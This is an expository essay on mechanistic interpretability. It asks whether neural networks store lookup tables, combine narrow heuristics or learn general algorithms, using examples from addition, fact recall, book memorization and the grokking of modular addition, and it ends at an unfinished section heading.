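# Memorized associations, bags of heuristics and general algorithms inside neural networks

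## Tables, narrow rules and algorithms, and how to look for them in a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training process sets them by running many examples through the network and adjusting the weights a little each time, until the outputs match the examples well. The finished network can be very good at its task without its makers knowing how it works. Two systems can give the same answers although one retrieves them from storage and the other works them out. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that test scores, which record only inputs and outputs, are weak evidence about the mechanism that connects them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this mechanism directly by examining the inside of trained networks.

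### One sum, several mechanisms

A lookup table is a list that pairs each input with its output. A table for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers. To add 47 and 38, the system finds the entry for that pair and copies out 85, but that entry doesn't help it add 47 and 39.

A system can get all 10,000 sums right with 541 entries by combining two rules. One gives the last digit of the answer and needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The other estimates the size of the answer by rounding each number to the nearest five and adding the results. It needs 441 entries, one for each pair of the 21 possible rounded values. For 47 + 38, the first rule gives a last digit of 5, and the second gives 45 + 40 = 85. Each rounding is off by at most two, so the true sum lies between 81 and 89, and 85 is the only number in that range that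 ends in 5.

That success is a bit fragile, though. If the size rule rounds to the nearest ten, 47 and 38 become 50 and 40, but pairs that round this way can have sums from 80 to 98. Both 85 and 95 fall in that range and end in 5, so the rules don't determine which is correct. Rules like these are heuristics. Each one applies to a limited set of inputs or determines only part of the answer, and it may be wrong on some of those inputs. A bag of heuristics is a collection of many such rules whose separate contributions combine to produce an answer, with no single procedure over them.

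The addition method that children learn at school is a general algorithm, one compact procedure that gives the right output for every input of a class, including inputs never seen before. To add 47 and 38, a child adds the last digits, 7 + 8 = 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds the next digits and the carry, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

But the school method contains a table, because the child has memorized 7 + 8 = 15 and the other 99 digit sums and looks them up. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a system are table-like, and how many inputs each part is used for, than to ask whether the whole system is a lookup table. In the full table, the entry for 47 + 38 is used for one sum. An entry in the finer size rule is used for up to 25, and an entry in the last-digit rule for 100. The school entry for 7 + 8 is used for 199 of the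 10,000 sums (100 with those digits in the units place, plus 100 with them in the tens place, minus one because 77 + 88 has them in both) and for an unlimited number of longer sums.

### Compactness, reach and sharing

The school method is short to write down, gives right answers far beyond any examples the pupil practised on, and reuses the same few parts. These three properties often occur together, so they are easy to treat as one. Distinguishing them clarifies much of the disagreement about what networks learn.

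A mechanism can be compact and still work only on a narrow range of inputs. Language models usually write a number from left to right, so the model must settle the leading digit before it has produced the digits to the right, where carries come from. One simple approach is to check only the next pair of digits for a carry. This fails for 47 + 58, because the tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry until the carry from 7 + 8 brings the total to 105. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, report that language models rely on this kind of one-digit lookahead. It works fairly well, though not perfectly, for two numbers and fails for longer lists, where the carries are more complicated. The rule is very short, and its limits don't come from memorizing sums.

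A system can also reuse its parts across many inputs and still handle only a limited range. In the two-rule adder, most entries are used in dozens of sums, yet for 347 + 138 the system can give only the final digit, 5, because its size rule stops at 100. A part can even serve inputs that look unrelated. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, uses its machinery for numbers to work out which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February.

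*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that generalization arises from shared computation. This may well be how networks come to handle new inputs, but the two-rule adder shows that sharing alone does not determine how wide a range of new inputs a network handles correctly.

Some tasks also largely determine which kind of mechanism a network can use. Addition follows a general rule, but which sport an athlete plays mostly does not, so knowing the sports of a thousand athletes helps little in predicting the next one's. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studied how a language model recalls such facts, treats pure memorization problems as a separate class, with its own limits on what an explanation could look like. Finding that a network uses a table for such a task is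 therefore little evidence about how it does addition.

### Tables of seen pairs and complete tables

Suppose researchers train a network on 7,000 of the 10,000 sums and keep the other 3,000 only for testing, as held-out data. A table of the training sums has no entries for the held-out ones, so it scores perfectly in training but no better than guessing on the held-out data. Researchers can therefore detect such a table with a held-out test.

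In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a table of another kind. A very large team of programmers goes through every string of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour and picks out those that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. A simple machine stores these strings. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it searches for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block discusses a rough estimate that the list would hold 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, based on 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour. He writes that the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence", and he used it to argue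 that a system can give sensible replies without being intelligent.

Block's table contains every possible input, so no test within the hour would expose it. Such a table would be impractically large, but Block's argument requires only that it be logically possible. A table for two-digit addition needs just 10,000 entries, a tiny number by the standards of current networks.

Block's programmers thought of every reply in advance, whereas training can only store answers that the data contain. If a network has seen 7,000 sums and gets the other 3,000 right, it did not retrieve those 3,000 from a table of observed pairs. But we can't tell from the score whether it used the school method, a pair of rules like the ones above or something stranger. If training covered all 10,000 sums, even a perfect score is compatible with a complete table, and ruling one out requires looking inside the network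 or testing it on larger numbers.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Millière and Buckner give the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for which 940 was one token but 941 was two, "9" and "41". This matters for arithmetic because, if 47 arrives as a single token, a digit-by-digit method has no separate 4 or 7 to start from. The network must first recover the digits or do without them.

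For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as a fixed entry for that token, so every transformer begins with a small lookup table. Each layer in turn takes the list as input and adds the result of its computation back to it.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the computing. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the text "47 + 38 =", the answer has to appear after the equals sign, so attention heads must bring information about both numbers to that position. MLP layers process the stream at each token separately, using many simple units called neurons. Roughly, a neuron becomes active when the stream contains a certain pattern, and then adds a certain set of numbers to the stream. A neuron could be active only for 47 and 38 and raise the score of 85, which would amount to a table entry.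 Another could be active whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its prediction for what comes next.

Researchers call a subset of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons and attention heads mostly do more than one job or take part in more than one circuit. A single neuron is often active for several unrelated things, and attention heads show the same mixture. A table entry, if there is one, may therefore be spread over many neurons that also take part in other entries.

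### Probes

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its internal activity, the numbers it computes, changes with every input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from this activity. To look for a carry, they would run a few thousand sums through the network, save the residual stream at the equals sign each time, label each saved copy by whether the last digits add up to ten or more, and train the probe on these examples. If the probe then correctly labels sums it was not trained on, the information is present at that point in the network.

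A probe can find information in a network's activity that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing wooden letters into a pond. With good enough instruments one could reconstruct the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In the case of addition, a network that runs on a pure table still has 47 and 38 somewhere in its activity, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to work out the carry from those two numbers, even though the network never does. Simple probes are less likely to do this, but they can still find information that the network doesn't use. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which other experiments then have to confirm. Probes also miss anything that nobody thought to label.

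### Ablation

Researchers can test whether a part matters by switching it off and seeing what goes wrong, which is called ablation. In the addition example, the results would differ between the candidate mechanisms. Removing one entry from the full table makes one sum fail. Removing the entry for 7 + 8 from the school method makes 199 fail. Removing the carry makes 47 + 38 come out as 75 and causes the same error in every other sum whose last digits add up to ten or more, which is 4,500 of the 10,000 sums in all. The number and pattern of failures are therefore evidence of how many inputs a part serves.

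Real ablations are messier than this. It isn't obvious what turning a part "off" should mean. Researchers usually set the part's output to zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. They consider the part's average output a slightly more principled substitute. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score answers, includes a similar warning that zeros push the network into states outside its normal range. Some of the failures may then result from the unusual state and have little to do with the missing part. An ablation also removes everything the part did. If removing a head makes the network fail at 47 + 38, the head may have supplied the carry, or it may only have marked the text as arithmetic.

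Researchers can also make the opposite error and underestimate a part's importance, because in some networks other heads take over when they disable the one that normally does the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which the replacements made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed such backup behaviour among the unsolved difficulties.

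### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers save the network's internal activity on one input, then run the network on a second input while overwriting one part's activity with the saved values. They check whether the output shifts towards the answer to the first input. The choice of inputs matters because the method can only detect parts that handle the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates the parts that deal with language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark.

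For sums, 47 + 38 = 85 and 41 + 34 = 75 make a good pair because the tens digits are the same and both answers end in 5, but only 47 + 38 has a carry. Suppose that copying one part's activity from the run on 47 + 38 into the run on 41 + 34 changes the answer from 75 to 85. That part could hold either the carry or the rough size of the answer, since the two answers also differ by ten. To distinguish these, the same activity can be copied into the run on 21 + 14 = 35, where the answer would change to 45 if the part holds the carry and to 85 if it holds the rough size. One successful patch therefore shows where a difference between inputs matters, but it can take several more, with well-chosen inputs, to show what the part contributes.

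The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from the intact run into the altered one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. The 8 in 85 needs both the digit sum 4 + 3 and the carry. If the altered input is 12 + 21, which has different tens digits and no carry, restoring only the carry gives 43 and restoring only the digit sum gives 73. Neither part looks sufficient, although damaging either one ruins the original answer. If two parallel routes each produce the whole answer, restoring either one is enough, but damaging only one changes nothing. A researcher who tested only for necessity would then conclude that neither route matters. A network that uses many overlapping rules could easily produce this result.

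Patching results also hold only for the inputs that the researchers compared. When researchers assemble a circuit from many patches, they commonly judge it by its average performance over a whole task. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that such circuits can match the full network well on average but poorly on individual inputs. This is a serious weakness for distinguishing tables and narrow rules from general algorithms, because a set of narrow rules that gets most sums right also has a good average. The individual errors are more informative. A table of observed pairs fails on sums left out of training. A size rule that is too coarse gives answers that are ten too high or too low. A missing carry gives answers that are always ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more.

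## The case that networks mainly retrieve stored associations

A stored association is a link in a network's weights from a particular input or subject to a particular output or fact, such as from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". Many critics of language models think that good answers come mostly from enormous numbers of such links, with some recombination. Block's hypothetical conversation machine uses only such links. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write that the sceptical view treats language models as real-world approximations of that machine, though somewhat more flexible.

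### The training task and the mechanism

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is an early source for this view, though its main subject is meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands and learns to predict one speaker's replies to the other. The octopus can manage small talk. But when an islander threatened by an angry bear asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to any object. To keep passing as the other speaker, it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs", since people always have new things to say.

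*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) lists this remark among statements of the lookup-table view. That seems a little unfair to Bender and Koller. They argue that storage would run out, and they accept that models learn something about syntax and about which words are similar. They don't say that a table produces the answers models get right.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues went further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describing a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine. Yetman points out that this description can be read in two ways. It may describe the task, which nobody disputes is to produce text that follows the statistics of other text. Or it may describe the mechanism, with the model drawing its output at random from a learned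 table of combinations, which is a substantial claim about what happens inside the model.

Later defences often move from a claim about how models are trained to a claim about what their weights contain. Yetman's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes a co-author of the parrots paper, who calls parroting "central to how LLMs learn" because training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text. The co-author then concludes that the finished model associates each piece of text with numbers about the sequences it tends to occur in. Yetman also quotes Dentella and colleagues, who claimed in 2024 that language models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns".

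The training task doesn't determine whether a network retrieves answers or computes them. A model that has to continue "47 + 38 =" gets the same reward for 85 whether it looked up the pair or carried the 1. A better argument for retrieval than one based on the task starts from the size of the training data, which contain answers to most of the questions people ask, often many times over. Storing those answers improves prediction, and large networks have a lot of room for them. Retrieval would then be the default explanation for a correct answer, and anyone who claims that the network does more than retrieve would have to show it. This argument depends on networks having enough room to store the answers and using it to do so.

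### Fitting random labels

The classic evidence on whether networks have room to store associations comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) randomly relabeled a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. They then trained ordinary image networks on these photographs with the same settings they had used for the correct labels.

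The networks learned the random labels perfectly. On new photographs they scored about 10%, no better than chance, which is the best possible result when the labels follow no rule. Training took only somewhat longer than with the true labels. The networks even fit random labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with noise.

A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. One of the successful networks had about 1.6 million weights, so it had to store about a tenth of a bit per weight. Morris and colleagues (2025) later estimated that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so the image network was probably far below its capacity.

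The experiment by Zhang and colleagues ruled out the idea that networks do well on new images because they are too small to memorize the old ones. But random labels leave nothing to learn except the individual pairs, so any network that lowers its training error must store them. With true labels, the same kind of network also fitted the training set perfectly and then classified up to 89% of unseen photographs correctly, which a lookup table of training photographs can't do. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared training on real and random data and found that networks learn simple shared patterns first and fit the exceptions later. The capacity to memorize everything is therefore poor evidence that a network does so whenever it can.

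### Books in the weights

Language models can reproduce some texts exactly, which is direct evidence that they use their capacity to memorize. These texts are exceptions to a claim by the writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy in which, as Yetman quotes him, "you'll never get an exact match" for a quotation.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. At every tenth character of a book, they gave a model the next 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the 50 after those. This probability is the product of 50 next-token probabilities, so a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only a 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% chance of producing the whole passage. They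 counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which still requires an average of about 87% per token.

Most models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first Harry Potter book, passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the text, and passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, the figures were 0.12% and 0.38%. Starting with only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the researchers used a deterministic procedure to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

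A good model can sometimes guess the next words of a text it has never seen, so reproducing a short passage is weak evidence that the model memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) looked at a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take. It also worked for a remark of similar length that a basketball player made in 2026, long after that model's training ended.

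To correct for this, they run the same test on comparable text that the model can't have memorized. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages from newer entries, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictable text. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to be text that the model had seen.

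The same comparison works for a book if its author has written a newer one. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues set a probability threshold using the author's later novel, which the model had not seen. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a probability above that threshold, but only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The researchers found practically no memorization of another book, *Killer Instinct*. Models can therefore hold much more text than anyone could get them to print, and the amount varies greatly between texts.

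This evidence is incompatible with the idea that training leaves only general statistics behind. But it concerns only one kind of behaviour, continuing a known text, and most requests to a language model ask for something else. For example, a user who asks which sport an athlete plays wants a fact that may appear in the training data in hundreds of different sentences.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

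To see how weights could hold such a fact, it helps to write out what an MLP layer computes. Let x be the residual stream at some token. Each neuron i has two lists of weights, kᵢ and vᵢ, and the layer adds to the stream

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. The product x·kᵢ measures how well the stream matches the pattern kᵢ, and the function f sets weak or negative matches to zero or close to it. The neuron then adds vᵢ to the stream in proportion to the match. Suppose the stream at the end of "Michael Jordan" matches one neuron's pattern with strength 4, and each unit of that neuron's activity raises the score of "basketball" by 0.5. The neuron raises the score by 2.

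Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading kᵢ as a key and vᵢ as the value stored under it. They took 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the texts often shared their last words, while in the upper layers they more often shared a subject, such as television programmes. Upper-layer values also tended to favour words that came next in those texts.

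MLP layers are the best candidate mechanism for the retrieval view, because they make up a large share of every transformer and their equations resemble those of a memory. But an MLP layer adds up all the entries that match the input to some degree, whereas a lookup table uses one entry at a time. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least two thirds of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. An MLP layer can work as a memory for exact items, but the same arithmetic can equally combine many weak matches into an answer that no entry contains.

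### Recalling and editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching to trace individual facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and saved all its internal activity. Next they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave that answer. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activity at one token and one layer, and recorded how much of the probability of "Seattle" was recovered.

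Across 1,000 facts, restoration helped most at the last token of the subject's name, where the effect came mainly from the middle MLP layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers, where attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject once its name is complete, and that attention heads later move the relevant fact to the position where the model must produce the answer.

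They then tried to overwrite a fact, for example to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The method treats the second half of an MLP layer as a matrix W that turns a key k into a value v. The key k\* for the Eiffel Tower is the layer's neuron activity at the end of the name, averaged over several texts. A search finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome". The edit is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ,

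where u is a list of numbers with uᵀk\* = 1. Multiplying out gives W′k\* = v\*, so the key now leads to the new value. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk, and the researchers chose u to keep this small for the keys that occur in ordinary text.

One such change to one matrix was enough to change the model's answer. The model also preferred the new answer on about 96% of rephrased prompts, while its answers about similar subjects stayed almost as accurate as before. This fits the view that the model retrieves stored associations very well, since a fact derived through a long chain of reasoning should be much harder to change in one place.

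The exact location of a stored fact is less certain. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that editing the layers where tracing located a fact worked hardly any better than editing other layers. A successful edit may therefore override a fact in a layer it passes through, rather than in the layer where the model stores it.

The links also seem to be one-way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the famous child only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name her son when given her name. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced this gap by also training models on reversed text. Each direction seems to need its own link, as one would expect if the model stored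 a list of associations rather than understanding a fact once and using it from either end.

### The sports of 1,500 athletes

The most thorough attempt to explain recall neuron by neuron failed, but the failure was instructive. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) used about 1,500 basketball, baseball and American football players whose sport Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, could name.

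The earliest layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name. After the next few MLP layers, a simple probe can read the athlete's sport from the residual stream at the last token of the name. Attention heads in later layers then move this information to the end of the prompt. The lookup therefore happens in about five MLP layers, which together have some 50,000 neurons.

The team considered two explanations of how those neurons do it. In one, single neurons recognize a combination of name tokens, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and write out what the model has stored about that person. In the other, the early layers scramble names into distinct codes and later layers look the codes up. Neither explanation matched the experiments well, and the team could not say which neurons held which facts or why.

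This is why the team came to treat pure memorization as a separate kind of problem. When a network computes a sum, a researcher can look for an intermediate result such as a carry, but there is no intermediate result to find between "Michael Jordan" and "basketball". If the facts are arbitrary, the way training spreads them over neurons is arbitrary too, and a full description of the mechanism might just repeat the list of athletes and their sports.

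Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while, and only afterwards learned facts about individuals. During the pause, they developed the attention circuits that recall depends on. A model seems to need these shared circuits before it can store individual facts efficiently.

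Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also saw signs of a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the state. Here the model retrieves two stored facts and chains them, and it may also have memorized the result.

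### Why any system must store arbitrary facts

Suppose the three sports were equally common among the 1,500 athletes and names gave no hint of the sport. Each athlete's sport would carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, or about 2,400 bits for all of them, and no method could reproduce the full list from much less. Real names may suggest a country, and a country a sport, which saves a little, but the rest has to be stored somewhere. Finding that a network stores these facts is therefore very little reason to fault it, because even a perfectly intelligent person would have to memorize them.

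The count is very different for addition, which doesn't require storing every answer. Each of the 10,000 two-digit sums has one of 199 possible answers, so a plain table takes about 76,000 bits. The school method needs only the 100 single-digit sums, which take about 425 bits, plus a few lines for the procedure.

Edits to a model's stored facts also work on rephrased prompts, which suggests that models retrieve even arbitrary facts through a representation of the subject rather than from a table of exact inputs. If people can ask about an athlete's sport in 20 ways, such a table needs 30,000 entries for 1,500 athletes. A network that first turns each wording into a representation of the athlete needs 1,500 associations, plus machinery that all the questions share.

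Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 case in which Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared for "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for photographs, but it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Work from 2025 found a similar pattern for eyes, and this pattern responded to the colon in a typed smiley face and to lines of code that draw an eye.

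A table of inputs could connect all of these to one entry only if someone had listed them beforehand. The network has to connect them before the lookup, using a computation it learned. Recalling facts therefore works roughly like school addition, in which a procedure leads to a table lookup, although the table of facts is far larger and can't be replaced by a rule.

The retrieval view explains recitation and the recall of isolated facts well. It also explains some odd failures of recall, such as when a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but often can't name her son when given her name. It can also explain how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, if the model has some way of chaining one retrieval to the next. It explains much less well how a network gives the right answer for a pair of numbers it never saw in training.

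## The case that networks learn general algorithms: modular addition

The best-understood network that gives right answers for pairs of numbers it never saw in training does addition modulo 113. This operation means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 13, much as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

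The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each answer carries log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network with roughly 227,000 weights on this task. If it can store close to the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues estimated for GPT-style models, it has room for about nine copies of the table. So if the network learns a method other than memorizing the table, lack of space isn't the reason.

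### A late jump on held-out sums

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and its answer appears at the equals sign. Each number is a single token rather than a string of digits, so at the start of training the numbers are 113 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicates that 56 comes after 55.

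Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and held out the other 8,940 or so. Training went through the same pairs 40,000 times (each pass is an epoch) and included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on most of the held-out ones. Accuracy on the held-out pairs changed little for thousands of epochs, then climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. Power and colleagues first reported such late jumps in 2022 and named them grokking.

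A table of training pairs can't produce this result, and Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what did.

### Adding by rotation

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 112 lie on a circle, and each step from one number to the next is a turn of k/113 of the full circle. The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round once in order. With k = 14, each step is 44.6° and the numbers go round 14 times before they return to the start. Adding 113 to any number adds k full turns, which leads back to the same point, so adding angles gives sums modulo 113 without a separate step to take the remainder.

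For k = 14, the number 55 lies at 293.1° and 71 lies at 286.7°. The angles add up to 579.8°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 219.8°, which is where 13 lies.

The network holds each angle as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Let θ = 2πk/113, so that the number a has the coordinates cos θa and sin θa. The network's fixed entry for each token supplies these. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two numbers with the angle-addition formulas that pupils learn in trigonometry:

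cos θ(a+b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

sin θ(a+b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb

At this point the network has the coordinates of the sum, and it still has to turn them into an answer. It gives every candidate answer c the score

cos θ(a+b−c) = cos θ(a+b) · cos θc + sin θ(a+b) · sin θc.

For a given candidate, cos θc and sin θc are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum that the output weights can compute directly. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer.

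A single frequency leaves a tiny margin. On the circle for k = 14, eight steps add up to almost exactly one full turn, so 21 lies right beside 13 and scores 0.998 when the answer is 13. The network solves this problem by adding up the scores from several circles:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

In the main training run, the network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for k = 35, the number 21 is nearly opposite 13, so its score is close to −1. The table shows rounded scores for four candidate answers to 55 + 71, with every frequency weighted equally, though the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

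| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The closest wrong answers are 29 and 110, which both score 2.59, well below 5. The same margin holds for every pair of numbers, because the score depends only on a + b − c.

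### Evidence that the network uses this method

Researchers can easily see a pattern in a network that isn't there, so Nanda and colleagues checked each step. Their main measure was the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one sum, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73. The trained network had a loss of 0.00000024 on the held-out pairs.

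The token entries could mix waves of 56 frequencies, but only six had appreciable strength after training, and the later parts of the network used only five of those. The researchers compared the formula with the network's scores for every combination of a, b and c, about 1.44 million scores. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted weight for each, accounted for 95% of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value, so the part of the scores that the formula left out was evidently making the predictions slightly worse.

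Ablations gave the strongest evidence. According to the explanation, only ten directions in the MLP layer's activity should matter, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of five frequencies. Deleting everything except these ten directions cut the loss in half, while deleting only these ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also hurt the network considerably, but removing any other single frequency did no harm. A table with a separate entry for each pair should behave very differently, since no small set of waves would reproduce all of its answers.

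The multiplication is the messiest step. Two of the attention heads do part of it, and the other two mostly strengthen the incoming waves. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow products of waves at one frequency. Replacing those neurons with the exact products raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 fit this description less well, so the explanation is very good but incomplete.

Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers. Every network they trained with weight decay that got the held-out pairs right used some version of the method.

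### Three phases of training

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they used two measurements to check when during training the network began to use them. Restricted loss keeps only these frequencies in the scores, so it indicates how well the rotation method works by itself. Excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training pairs, so it indicates how well the network could handle those pairs without the rotation method.

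In the first phase, up to about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was getting the training pairs right without using the five frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues call this phase memorization.

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary scores barely changed. But the excluded loss rose, which means that the network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on the five frequencies, and the restricted loss began to fall. In this phase, called circuit formation, the network was shifting from memorizing the training answers to computing them.

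The late jump came only in the third phase, cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized material that had been interfering with answers to the held-out pairs. When the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies earlier in training, the network did better on those pairs than it did intact.

For thousands of epochs, the network relied partly on a memorized table and partly on a general algorithm, and its accuracy on held-out pairs gave little sign of the change. Computing these two measurements requires already knowing the algorithm the network ends up with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues couldn't use theirs to predict when a jump in accuracy would come.

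The outcome also depends on the training conditions. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network never got past memorization in 40,000 epochs. With 60% or more, it learned the general method almost at once. With 30% of the pairs but no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other regularization, it kept its memorized answers. The same network can therefore learn either a table of answers or an algorithm, and weight decay can determine which.

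### The pizza method

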